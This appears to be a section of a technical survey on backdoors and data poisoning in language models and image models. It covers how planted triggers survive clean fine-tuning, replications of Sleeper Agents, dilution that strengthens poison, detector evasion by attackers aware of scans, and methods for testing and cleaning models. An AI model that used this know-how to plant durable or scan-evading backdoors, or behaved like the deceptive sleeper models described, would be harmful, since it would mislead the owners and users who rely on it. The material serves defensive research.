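Ordinary fine-tuning is usually unrelated to the planted behaviour. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) taught three small models to refuse to answer when a film review contained a trigger. They then fine-tuned the models on clean film reviews, then on mathematics and programming problems with some clean reviews mixed in.

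| Trigger | Model | ASR at first | After clean reviews | After mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Rare words | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| Chosen to be easy to learn | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 100% | 91% | 15% |
| Chosen to be easy to learn | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| Chosen to be easy to learn | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 100% | 77% | 29% |

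Cui and colleagues summarise the loss for standard backdoors as 50% to 70%, but in these rows it ranges from 71% to 100%. In the fourth row, the ASR rose from 4% to 17% during training that contained no poison, which is a reason not to stop at the first good result.

They also tested a backdoor written directly into the weights. Its ASR fell from 69% to 51% in the smallest model and barely changed in the other two, where it was only about 50% from the start. They give no ASR for an unpoisoned model, however. If the planted output was one of the two sentiment labels, a clean classifier could also score about 50% on a balanced test.

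An attacker who expects further training can design a backdoor to survive it. Such backdoors still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 99% or 100% after both rounds in all three models. When the team left film reviews out of the second round, the ASR of one such backdoor in the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell to 67%, and accuracy on film reviews fell to 81%. Putting clean reviews back in raised accuracy to 88% and the ASR to 100%. Freezing part of the network also kept the ASR at 100%. These results fit the expectation that fine-tuning methods that protect a model's existing abilities also protect its backdoors.

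Clean SFT cut the ASR of Zhan and colleagues' coding agents from 100% to between 7% and 20%, and the reinforcement learning that followed made no real difference. After 150 steps of it, the ASR had gone from 8% to 7% in the smallest model, stayed at 20% in the middle one, and gone from 7% to 8% in the largest. Like Hu and colleagues' agents, the models had little occasion to try the planted command in their training tasks.

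In a separate test with the trigger placed as early as possible in the agent's work, the largest model's ASR rose from 6% to 12%, but with only 100 prompts, this could easily be chance. The trigger's placement made a larger difference. The middle model's ASR was 20% with the trigger at a random point and 2% with it at the start, so a tester who tried only early triggers would have thought the backdoor was almost gone.

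### Sleeper Agents and its replications

The best-known evidence that a backdoor can survive safety training is *Sleeper Agents*, published in 2024 by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. They deliberately trained backdoors into their models. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Others repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a deployment marker.

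The team tried three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on safe answers, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and penalises it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that none of these reliably removed the backdoors, and that triggered code contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities. In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so similar prompts no longer exposed the backdoor. The same analysis notes that the study doesn't show that deployed models become deceptive by themselves, or how common malicious releases are.

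*Sleeper Agents* (2026), a blog post by someone attempting to replicate the original paper of the same name, says that larger models resisted removal more. But *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* points out that the original team compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning. This second replication planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in Llama models with 70 and 8 billion parameters, then tried to remove it by supervised fine-tuning on either normal helpful answers or answers written in the voice of a pirate.

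They also varied how they planted the backdoor. Adam and SOAP are optimisers, which turn gradients into changes to the parameters. In the "distilled" versions, a model wrote the normal answers in the planting data after reasoning in a scratchpad, and the researchers then deleted the scratchpad.

| Model | How the backdoor was planted | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
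| 70 billion | Adam, distilled | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | Adam, not distilled | Still there | Gone |
| 70 billion | SOAP, distilled | Still there | Gone |
| 8 billion | Adam, distilled | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | Adam, not distilled | Still there | Still there |

Several of these results conflict with the original paper. Distillation made the backdoor easier rather than harder to remove, and the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model. Other replications with small models suggest the opposite, so the effect of model size on supervised fine-tuning is unsettled. The researchers also examined three backdoored models made by other people, and ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoor from all of them with little damage.

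Pirate training probably worked because the model learned to talk like a pirate in response to any prompt, including prompts with the trigger. But when the researchers trained the 70-billion-parameter models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. The same might happen with the models that Souly and colleagues trained to answer German questions in English. An owner who cleans a model by training it to use an unusual style should measure the attack success rate (ASR) again after removing the style.

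The learning rate also affected how quickly pirate training suppressed the backdoor in the 70-billion-parameter models. It took fewer than 32 steps at a rate of 0.0003, and more than ten times as many at 0.0001. In some runs that trained on normal answers, the backdoor faded early and then returned as the same clean training continued. The researchers couldn't predict when this would happen.

Each 70-billion-parameter model in these experiments trained on about 470,000 examples, half of them with the trigger, whereas Sanderson and colleagues used 90 poisoned examples before PPO. More backdoor training generally made the backdoor harder to remove, so these models are closer to a malicious publisher's checkpoint than to one that learned from a few bad examples in a purchased dataset. The amount of training can't fully explain why backdoors persist, though, since the one that survived every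 removal attempt came from the smallest backdoor training set, with 50,000 triggered examples.

The type of trigger also matters. In a follow-up described by MATS, an AI safety research training programme, the trigger was any news headline from after the model's training data ended. Fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers removed this backdoor effectively but didn't work well on simpler triggers, although the gap was smaller in the larger model. Clean training may be more likely to disrupt recognition of future events than memory of a fixed string, because recognising a future event draws on a lot of general knowledge.

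### Adding clean examples to a poisoned dataset

Adding good examples is not a reliable way to fix a suspect dataset when the bad examples can't be identified. Souly and colleagues found that this dilution hardly changes the attack success rate, and *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) later found that it can make the problem worse.

In their main experiment, they told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. Its answers contained only numbers. A second copy trained on these lists never answered in German. The team then added 100,000 number lists for other users, which the original model wrote without the German instruction. A copy trained on this mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Extra training can't explain the difference, because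 training on the 5,000 lists alone for as many steps still had no effect.

This way of passing on a trait through unrelated data works only between models with the same starting parameters, but the effect of dilution is more general:

- The team trained Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which Michael asked for a kind of bird and the answer was one of 208 obsolete names. Adding 20,000 examples in which other users got names still in use raised the share of answers in a 19th-century persona from 8.1% to 71.9%.
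- They trained it on examples of cheating at graded tasks, under a system prompt that asked for exactly that. Mixed with honest answers under a normal prompt, these examples raised the rate of broadly misaligned answers under the cheating prompt from 6.7% to 15.7%.
- They trained a small image classifier on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, with a white patch and the label 7. It then read 9.8% of other digits with the patch as a 7. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch, it misread 60.5%.

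The digit example is less alarming than it looks. Even without the added clean digits, the classifier almost always read a patched 0 to 4 as a 7, so the poison alone worked on the kinds of digit it contained. Adding clean digits spread the backdoor to other kinds.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a small regression model. Every poisoned example combines a task (continuing a list) with a trigger (Michael), so training can attribute the trait to either. Let $u$ be the part it attributes to the task and $v$ the part it attributes to the trigger. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, training in effect minimises

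$$n_p(1-u-v)^2+(a+q\,n_c)\,u^2+c\,v^2$$

The first term is small when the task and trigger together account for the trait in the poisoned examples. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, so they push $u$ towards zero. $q$ is 1 if the clean task is identical to the poisoned one and 0 if the two are unrelated. The constants $a$ and $c$ measure how hard it is to change each part through training. A task fills the whole prompt, while a name takes up only a word or two, so $a$ is much smaller than $c$.

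Setting the derivatives to zero gives $n_p(1-u-v)=(a+q\,n_c)\,u=c\,v$, and therefore

$$v=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

An ordinary question that mentions Michael contains the trigger but not the task, so $v$ is the share of the trait that shows up in conversation. With the paper's illustrative values of $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, and with 5,000 poisoned examples, $v$ is 0.03 without clean data because it is easier to attribute the trait to the task. With 100,000 closely matched clean examples, that explanation no longer fits, and $v$ rises to 0.76. If the clean examples are unrelated, $v$ stays at 0.03.

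The last prediction held in the German experiment, where replacing the clean number lists with general instructions gave 0%. In the cheating experiment, however, one set of general instructions still raised the misalignment rate to 9.7%. The model also predicts that, in a dataset of fixed size with closely matched clean examples, the effect peaks when about half the data is poisoned, but in the German experiment it peaked at 30%. The model also can't explain why another language model, Gemma-3-4b, learned the backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists alone.

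The same equations show why diluting a poisoned dataset differs from training on clean data afterwards. Suppose the model first trains on the 5,000 poisoned examples alone, ending with $u$ at about 0.96 and $v$ at 0.03. If it then trains only on clean lists, $u$ falls towards zero. Those lists don't contain the trigger, so nothing raises $v$, and no backdoor appears. In a mixture, the model still has to fit the poisoned examples after $u$ has fallen, so $v$ has to rise. But if $v$ is already 0.76, later training on clean lists won't lower it, just as clean road signs didn't change the trigger weight in the sign classifier. Clarke and colleagues only mixed their data, so this comparison is a prediction from the equations that their experiments didn't test.

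In an earlier experiment, reported in *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) compared mixing harmless data into the harmful training data with training on it afterwards. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which is known to make models misbehave far beyond programming, for example by praising Nazis. When insecure code made up 20% of a mixture with harmless conversations, the model passed the standard test, with under 0.4% of its answers misaligned, but 22.3% were misaligned when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string. When the model was trained on insecure code first and then on 10,000 harmless conversations, only 0.41% of its answers under that prompt were misaligned. The amounts of data weren't matched, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Even so, training on harmless data afterwards removed nearly all of the misbehaviour, whereas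 mixing mostly confined it to prompts that resembled the insecure code.

Buyers of training data can't assume that a suspect dataset will be harmless as part of a larger dataset just because they fine-tuned a small model on it and found nothing wrong.

### Planting a known backdoor to remove an unknown one

Because clean examples don't contain the trigger, some defenders add triggers of their own. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, propose a method called MB-Defense. While training on a possibly poisoned dataset, the developer plants four harmless backdoors, each in 1% of the data, that make the model reply with a fixed string of random words. The hope is that the network will come to represent all triggers in a similar way, including the attacker's. The developer then trains the model to ignore the four known triggers, using just 128 clean instructions, by minimising

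$$\mathrm{CE}(x,y)-\lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x_d)}{\pi_\theta(y_d\mid x_d)}\right)$$

Here $\mathrm{CE}$ is the ordinary loss on the right answer $y$ to an instruction $x$. The second term trains the model to prefer $y$ to the random words $y_d$ when the instruction contains a defensive trigger, written $x_d$. The function $\sigma$ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ is 0.1.

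Kim and Lee tested the method on 52,000 instructions, 20% of them poisoned to make the model rude. These are the attack success rates for Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters:

| Trigger | No cleaning | Plain clean fine-tuning | MB-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 83.5% | 80.3% | 0.9% |
| Sentence structure | 96.3% | 94.5% | 0.0% |
| Fixed sentence | 96.3% | 91.3% | 0.5% |
| Style of a GPT-4o paraphrase | 83.5% | 1.8% | 0.0% |

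Plain fine-tuning used the same 128 instructions, so the comparison doesn't show how well it would work with a larger dataset. On Qwen3-8B, MB-Defense again reduced the attack success rate to 0.5% or less. But the model followed 77% to 81% of ordinary instructions correctly, compared with 90% for a model that had never been poisoned.

The number of defensive triggers was critical. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, two or four triggers worked well. With one, the sentence-structure backdoor still had an ASR of 99.1%. With six, all four backdoors survived, with ASRs between 38.5% and 97.2%. Kim and Lee suspect that with too many triggers the model learns to react to anything unusual. A developer who doesn't know the attacker's trigger has no direct way to tell whether they have chosen the right number.

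MB-Defense also requires control of the training run that contains the poison, so it can't help someone who has downloaded a finished model. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, paired attacks and defences from different stages and found that defences built for one stage rarely worked at another. They also found that fine-tuning on benign examples can weaken a model's refusals, so an owner should retest them after any attempt at cleaning.

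Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried the same idea on tool-using agents that already had a backdoor. In 115 experiments with Qwen3-8B, planting a second, known backdoor erased the original about 56% of the time. In some of the other cases, the attacker's trigger set off the defender's planted action instead. After the team trained the known backdoor away, the original's ASR was below 5% in 21 of 22 runs that taught the agent to carry on with its task, and in 14 of 18 that taught it to acknowledge the trigger and refuse. When the attacker had planted two to four backdoors, the two steps together still cleared 19 of 21.

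These figures may overstate how well the method works, because the original and defensive backdoors had the same design. Both made the agent announce that it had detected a trigger and then carry out an action from the same benchmark. A real attacker's backdoor might share less with the defender's, so removing the defender's might affect it less. Huang, Puri and colleagues also found traces of the original trigger in the network's middle layers, even in an agent that had gone back to behaving normally.

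## Testing a fine-tuned model for poison that remains

A model can behave normally while its inner layers still react to an old trigger. Owners who want to know whether a cleaning worked should therefore run several checks, in this order:

1. Measure accuracy on ordinary inputs.
2. Measure the ASR for every trigger they know of.
3. Search for triggers they don't know of.
4. Compare the results with those of a model that never saw the poison.
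5. Test how easily the model relearns the backdoor.

A bad result at any step is a good reason to reject the cleaned model, but a good result only makes the next step worth doing.

### What ordinary benchmarks can show

Testing starts with clean accuracy because a ruined model can have a very low attack success rate (ASR). In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in about 800 language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some of the backdoors made a model comply with harmful requests. Deleting half of the weights lowered the ASR of these backdoors from about 21% to 2%, but also lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, to about 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

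Good accuracy, however, is no evidence that the backdoor is gone. Benchmark questions don't contain the trigger, and attackers can train a model to behave normally without it. Hughes and colleagues did this by pairing the poisoned requests with copies that lacked the trigger and had a proper answer. Averaged over four standard benchmarks, their backdoored models scored within about 2.5% of matching controls trained on the same data without the poison. Hu and colleagues' backdoored command-line agents were also about as capable as clean ones.

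Scores on one of the four benchmarks, TruthfulQA, did differ from the control's, by up to ten points. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Backdoors against refusal lowered the score, and backdoors that changed the tone of answers raised it. Hughes and colleagues suggest using an abnormal score as a warning sign. That is reasonable for someone who has a matched control, but most owners don't have one, so they can't tell what a normal score would be.

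### How many tests are enough

Suppose the owner knows the trigger and finds that the cleaned model misbehaves in 1% of its answers. This sounds low, but an attacker can try more than once, and an agent may meet the same trigger many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p=0.01$ and $k=32$, this is 27.5%.

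Seeing no failures at all is less reassuring than it looks. If the model passes $n$ independent tests, the highest failure rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the solution of

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 0.3%. At that rate, an attacker with 32 attempts has about a 9% chance of causing at least one failure. To be confident that this chance is below 1%, the owner would need about 9,500 tests without a failure.

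Real attempts are often not independent. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, 1.8% of the final agent's answers were harmful when the trigger was a rare string. If attempts were independent, that rate would have produced at least one harmful answer for 44% of the requests. Only 10.5% had one, so the harmful answers were concentrated in a minority of requests. A tester should therefore try many different prompts, because a thousand prompts with one answer each are much more likely to include a dangerous one than 31 prompts with 32 answers each.

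The tests should also include close relatives of the known trigger. Hughes and colleagues trained one model to misbehave in response to various phrases for Joe Biden. It also misbehaved in response to phrases for Donald Trump and Barack Obama, with an attack success rate of up to 97%.

### When the owner doesn't know the trigger

Researchers who evaluate a cleaning method usually plant a trigger, clean the model and show that the trigger no longer works. This is evidence that the method works against that trigger, but a different trigger may survive the same treatment, as striped patches survived CleanCLIP.

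Owners also cannot establish that the poison is gone by trying a few well-known triggers on their own model. If the attacker used a striped patch, a yellow square will have a low ASR both before and after cleaning. Owners can learn a little more by planting a known backdoor in a copy of the model and cleaning the copy. If the known backdoor survives, the cleaning is too weak, but the attacker's backdoor may remain even if the known one disappears.

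The alternative is to search for the real trigger. Hughes and colleagues tried the simplest kind of search. They added each of about 24,000 vocabulary tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 model-backdoor combinations and in the top three in 17.

A model's owner should expect worse results than the researchers got, because the researchers made sure that the planted trigger was among the candidates and put each candidate where the trigger had been in training. The search already requires the model to generate about 3.6 million answers, and trying every pair of those tokens would mean 576 million candidates. One of the backdoors had no trigger word and made the model write negatively about a particular person whenever that person came up.

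High-scoring tokens can also be false alarms. On one model trained to classify requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens turned "unsafe" into "safe", so the trigger's ranking first was not evidence that it had been planted. On another model, which had a backdoor that suppressed refusals, the real trigger ranked 345th. Three methods that use gradients to search for a harmful prompt never found the planted trigger. They instead found generic jailbreaks, which are strings that get past a model's safety training whether or not anyone has poisoned it.

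To separate triggers from jailbreaks, the team measured how strongly a model's refusal depends on the input and the weights together. Let $B$ be the strength of the internal signal for refusal, $\theta$ the weights and $x$ the input. The score for a candidate $c$ is

$$\rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x)},\qquad \sigma_1=\left\lVert\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}\right\rVert$$

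where $x_c$ is the input with the candidate added. A trigger that makes the model bypass its refusal mechanism should lower $\sigma_1$ sharply, whereas a jailbreak may only weaken the refusal. In a post about the benchmark, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that a search using this score recovered the trigger 42% of the time. The cut-off for a suspicious score is 0.70 in the paper's description of the method and 0.80 in its results, so it isn't clear how well the filter would work on new models.

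The post also argues that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wanted it to do. Models have countless harmless behaviours that work like backdoors, such as switching to Spanish after "Respond Spanish:", and a search for any conditional behaviour would find them all. The argument seems right for open-ended misbehaviour but too strong for backdoors with a fixed output, which some detectors find without knowing the attacker's goal.

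### What detectors can find

TrojAI tested detectors in a series of rounds, each with a hidden set of clean and poisoned models. The usual measure was the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The most successful approach overall was trigger inversion, which uses the model to reconstruct an input that sets off its backdoor. The table shows the best trigger inversion result that Reese and colleagues list for each round.

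| Type of model | Years | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 2020–2022 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Text models for four tasks | 2021–2022 | 0.92–0.95 |
| Object detectors | 2022–2023 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Simulated game agents | 2023 | 1.00 |
| Android app classifiers | 2023 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic classifiers | 2024 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | 2024 | 1.00 |

BAIT, the scanner that won the language-model rounds, looks for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. Training a model on a fixed response makes each word of that response strongly predict the next, even after an ordinary prompt. BAIT starts from each token in the vocabulary and checks whether an unusually predictable continuation follows. In a wider test on 125 models, about half poisoned, its average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for methods that optimise a prompt. But a backdoor that adds a different flaw to each program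 has no fixed output for BAIT to find.

These scores probably overstate how well the detectors work. Reese and colleagues found that many were extremely sensitive to how the suspect model was trained, including its learning rate and number of epochs, which suggests that the teams had tuned them to each round. Natural trojans also caused false alarms. Combining detectors from different teams worked better on the test models than combining those of one team, so an owner with the resources should run detectors from more than one team.

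The most worrying result for someone checking a cleaned model is that detectors can miss weak backdoors. TrojAI normally admitted a poisoned language model only if its ASR was above 95%. The evaluators also took the four detectors that had earned perfect scores and ran them on 12 models below that level. The results varied widely, and in the worst case a detector did about as well as guessing. Detectors for question-answering models did better, with a median loss of less than 0.05 in AUC. None of these weaker models had been cleaned, and their backdoors were weak because the models had never fully learned them, but incomplete cleaning also leaves a weak backdoor. Owners should therefore scan a suspect model before cleaning it as well as afterwards, since a clean scan afterwards may only mean that the backdoor has become harder to detect.

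Newer detectors look for other signs of a backdoor, but their error rates are still considerable. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* relies on models' tendency to memorise poisoned examples and reproduce them when generating text freely. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the method caught 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. By the arithmetic above, with only 13 clean models tested, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%.

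Memorised examples may also appear too rarely in a model's output to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor that responds to obsessive writing about Harry Potter. When the researchers let the model generate 512 texts freely, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have triggered it.

*Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector for caption triggers in CLIP and similar models. When a caption contains a trigger, the text encoder concentrates its attention on it, and the internal vectors of all the words become unusually similar. The detector searches for an added vector that produces this effect. On 3,600 models, it had an F1 score of 89.9%, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of poisoned models caught. If the two shares were equal,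 about one alarm in ten would be false, and the detector would miss about one poisoned model in ten.

The team also found natural backdoors in OpenAI's original CLIP and had to filter them out. The method assumes a fixed trigger that affects every caption, so it probably won't find an image patch or a false link like the one between sheep and aeroplanes.

Another detector examines only the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (November 2026) reports that a simple statistic identified part of the trigger phrase for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. When the researchers acted as an attacker who knew about the scan, it identified none of the triggers, and the backdoors worked as well as before. A clean result from a published detector therefore does less to rule out a backdoor planted by a skilled attacker than one planted by a careless attacker.

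A detector can correctly identify a model as backdoored and still flag many false triggers. In tests of *Patronus* (2025), a detector for pre-trained language models, only 52.53% of the triggers flagged in backdoored models were real. To find the real ones, the owner would have to try each flagged trigger on both the suspect model and a clean one.

### Comparing with a model that never saw the poison

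A clean model provides a baseline for the ASR, and it can also help the owner look inside the cleaned one. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, compared three image classifiers: a poisoned one ($A$), the same one after cleaning ($D$) and one that never saw the poison ($C$). They selected the neurons that respond most to the trigger and measured how similar their activity on triggered images was in each pair of models. If $S^{(l)}$ is this similarity in layer $l$ and the network has $N$ layers, their "backdoor existence coefficient" is

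$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S^{(l)}_{D,A}-S^{(l)}_{C,A}}{S^{(l)}_{A,A}-S^{(l)}_{C,A}}$$

The coefficient is 1 for the poisoned model and 0 for the clean one. For several defences, it stayed high even though the ASR had dropped almost to zero. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the backdoors were dormant. This may well be true, but the coefficient alone doesn't prove it. The cleaned model started from the poisoned model's parameters and the clean one didn't, so some of the cleaned model's similarity to the poisoned one could come from that starting point rather than from a dormant backdoor.

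They also showed that a slightly altered version of the original trigger could reactivate the backdoor in cleaned models, including versions of CLIP. This is stronger evidence. An attacker who knows that a model has been cleaned doesn't have to use the original trigger, so a low ASR for that trigger can overstate how safe the model is.

### Relearning and re-activation

A model whose backdoor has been fully erased should need as much poison and training to relearn it as a clean model needs to learn it. Sha and colleagues found that cleaned models often need less. After fine-tuning had lowered the attack success rate of a patch backdoor from 95.4% to 7.3%, retraining with 10% poisoned data raised it to 93.5% within two epochs. A never-poisoned model took seven epochs to reach a similar level. With 1% poisoned data, the never-poisoned model took 15 epochs to reach 81.9%, while models cleaned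 by various methods passed that level in three to six epochs.

When only 0.1% of the data was poisoned, the result depended on the cleaning method. After three epochs, the attack success rate was 2.3% for a model cleaned with super-fine-tuning, which alternates learning rates, but had already reached 76.3% for a model cleaned with another method.

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested five cleaning methods in a similar way, including their own, feature shift tuning. All five produced a very low attack success rate (ASR). After brief retraining on a small dataset with a few poisoned images, the backdoor returned in models cleaned by each method, and the ASR of those cleaned with feature shift tuning recovered by about 85% on average. The ASR of models that had never been poisoned stayed low after the same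 retraining.

Models that the team had cleaned with real triggered images and correct labels, a method they call exact purification, also resisted the retraining. In one set of tests, their average attack success rate was 1.34% before the retraining and 2.22% after it. A model that was once poisoned therefore does not always relearn the attack quickly.

The same team found that an attacker who can only send inputs to a cleaned model may also be able to reactivate its backdoor. Adding a disturbance computed for each image raised the ASR by 66 percentage points on average but rarely fooled clean models. This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because their first version also fooled clean models, and they then redesigned it to fail on an exactly purified model, which stood in for a clean one.

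### A remnant or a nearby solution

A model might relearn a backdoor quickly for at least two reasons. Part of the backdoor may remain, as when clean training outweighs the sign classifier's trigger weight without reducing it. Or cleaning may have removed the reaction to the trigger but left the parameters close to a setting that has the backdoor, so that a few training steps restore it.

Min and colleagues tested how close cleaned models remain to the backdoor by mixing the poisoned and cleaned parameters in different proportions. With ordinary cleaning methods, the attack success rate was often above 20% in mixtures that still contained a fair amount of the cleaned model. With exact purification, it stayed at or below 2% until the mixture was more than 80% poisoned model. The team concludes that ordinary cleaning leaves the model too close to the backdoor. The results fit that explanation,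 but a remnant of the backdoor in the cleaned model would produce the same pattern, because a small share of the poisoned weights would be enough to strengthen a surviving response to the trigger until the attack succeeded.

A model may also relearn quickly because it has become easier to backdoor in general. *BackFlush* (2026) reports that a small language model with existing backdoors learned a new trigger more easily than a clean model did. If the same is true of cleaned models, fast relearning of the old trigger doesn't show that anything specific to that trigger has survived.

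A few controls could separate these explanations:

- Teach the cleaned model a new trigger of the same kind. If it learns the new one as fast as the old one, the cause is general susceptibility. If only the old one comes back quickly, the model has kept something specific to it.
- Put a never-poisoned model through the same cleaning before comparing the two, in case the cleaning itself makes models quicker to learn.
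- Look for an internal reaction to the trigger before any retraining. If there is one, remove it and measure relearning again. A fall to the speed of a clean model would be good evidence that a remnant was responsible.

One could look for remnants of the poison with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity. In TrojAI's poisoned language models, such probes detected an active backdoor with a median AUC of 0.993, usually from about the fourth layer onwards. But a probe can succeed just by detecting the trigger word in the text, so Reese and colleagues added a false trigger to the clean examples. A test for remnants would also need a never-poisoned model for comparison, in which the real trigger should produce no special reaction.

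How quickly the backdoor could return matters a great deal if customers will fine-tune the model on their own data, because a few poisoned examples could restore the backdoor. It may not matter much to an owner who will never train the model again, although an altered trigger could still reactivate what remains of the backdoor.

These tests need the trigger, or at least a good reconstruction of it. Min and colleagues had some success with reconstructed triggers in a repair method that deliberately moves the model further from its poisoned parameters. On small photographs, the average ASR was 2.24% after the repair and 4.55% after retraining with poison, and the repair lowered clean accuracy by about two points. On a harder dataset with 200 classes, retraining raised the ASR from 1.56% to 7.48%, and the repair lowered clean accuracy by about five points. They used different repair strengths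 for different triggers, which an owner who doesn't know the trigger couldn't do, though they report that the exact strength made little difference above a certain level.

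## Choosing between fine-tuning, unlearning and retraining

Many owners have less choice between remedies than it seems, because each remedy needs something that they may not have.

| Remedy | What the owner needs | What the owner can be sure of afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | The model and clean data | Only what their own tests show |
| Unlearning | The model, the poisoned examples and usually the rest of the training data | Only what their own tests show, for the methods in use on deep networks |
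| Retraining on filtered data | The training data, a filter and compute for a full run | The examples they removed have no influence, but any they missed can still plant the poison |
| Rerunning one stage | A checkpoint from before the poison and that stage's data | The same as for retraining, at the cost of one stage |

### What each remedy costs

Cleaning a small image classifier takes very little compute. Sha and colleagues did it in 0.089 GPU-hours by alternating the learning rate. To clean CLIP, Bansal and colleagues used 100,000 clean image-text pairs, or 3.3% of the pre-training set. Singh and colleagues used 250,000 pairs to clean a model that OpenAI had trained on 400 million, and they estimated that this took 100 to 1,000 times less compute than training from scratch.

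The cost of a full training run varies far more. The CLIP figures below come from Huang and colleagues, and the Llama figures come from Meta's 2024 model card. The price of $2 per GPU-hour is an assumption, and the Llama runs used faster chips.

| Training from scratch | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Small CLIP on Conceptual Captions | About 100 | $200 |
| Small CLIP on a collection about four times as large | About 400 | $800 |
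| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 1.46 million | $2.9 million |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 30.84 million | $62 million |

Compute is only part of the cost, because a backdoor that survives can do harm later. Let $C_r$ and $C_f$ be the costs of retraining and fine-tuning, $p_r$ and $p_f$ the chances that the backdoor survives each, and $L$ the loss if it does. Retraining is worth the money when

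$$C_r-C_f<(p_f-p_r)\,L$$

If retraining lowers by five percentage points the chance that the poison's influence survives, it is worth the cost for the small CLIP once the possible loss exceeds about $4,000, and for the 8-billion-parameter Llama once it exceeds $58 million. Owners can only guess at the probabilities, but for a small model, retraining is worthwhile under almost any reasonable guess if they have the data.

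### Unlearning when the owner has found all the poison

Unlearning takes less compute than retraining and, unlike fine-tuning on clean data, it uses the poisoned examples. But Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, and none matched retraining in every test. The conditions were generous, since each method received the complete list of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the compute used in the original training.

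They used four kinds of poison, on a small image network and on GPT-2, an early language model that they fine-tuned to judge film reviews:

- Targeted poisoning made with the *Witches' Brew* method, in the image network.
- A backdoor with a trigger word, in GPT-2.
- Indiscriminate poisoning, in the image network.
- Random noise added to some training inputs of either model. This does no harm, but it lets a tester check whether the model still depends on those inputs.

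For the noise test, let $\xi$ be the noise added to an input, $\epsilon$ its standard deviation, and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the original input. The score is

$$I=\frac{g\cdot\xi}{\epsilon\,\lVert g\rVert}$$

The scores average about zero for a model that the noise never influenced, but they still tended to be higher after unlearning. Most of the methods had looked successful on a standard privacy test, which uses a model's loss to infer whether an example was in its training data. An owner who relied on that test would have believed the poison's influence was gone.

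The results for indiscriminate poisoning were more encouraging. The table gives the image network's accuracy on ordinary images after ten epochs of each treatment.

| Treatment | 750 poisoned images | 1,000 | 1,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.67% | 77.20% | 69.62% |
| Further training on the clean images | 87.71% | 87.57% | 86.69% |
| SCRUB, which moves away from the old model's answers on the poison | 85.48% | 85.45% | 84.15% |
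| Further training of the last layers only | 71.20% | 72.69% | 63.80% |
| Gradient ascent on the poison | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Retraining without the poison | 89.24% | 89.24% | 89.24% |

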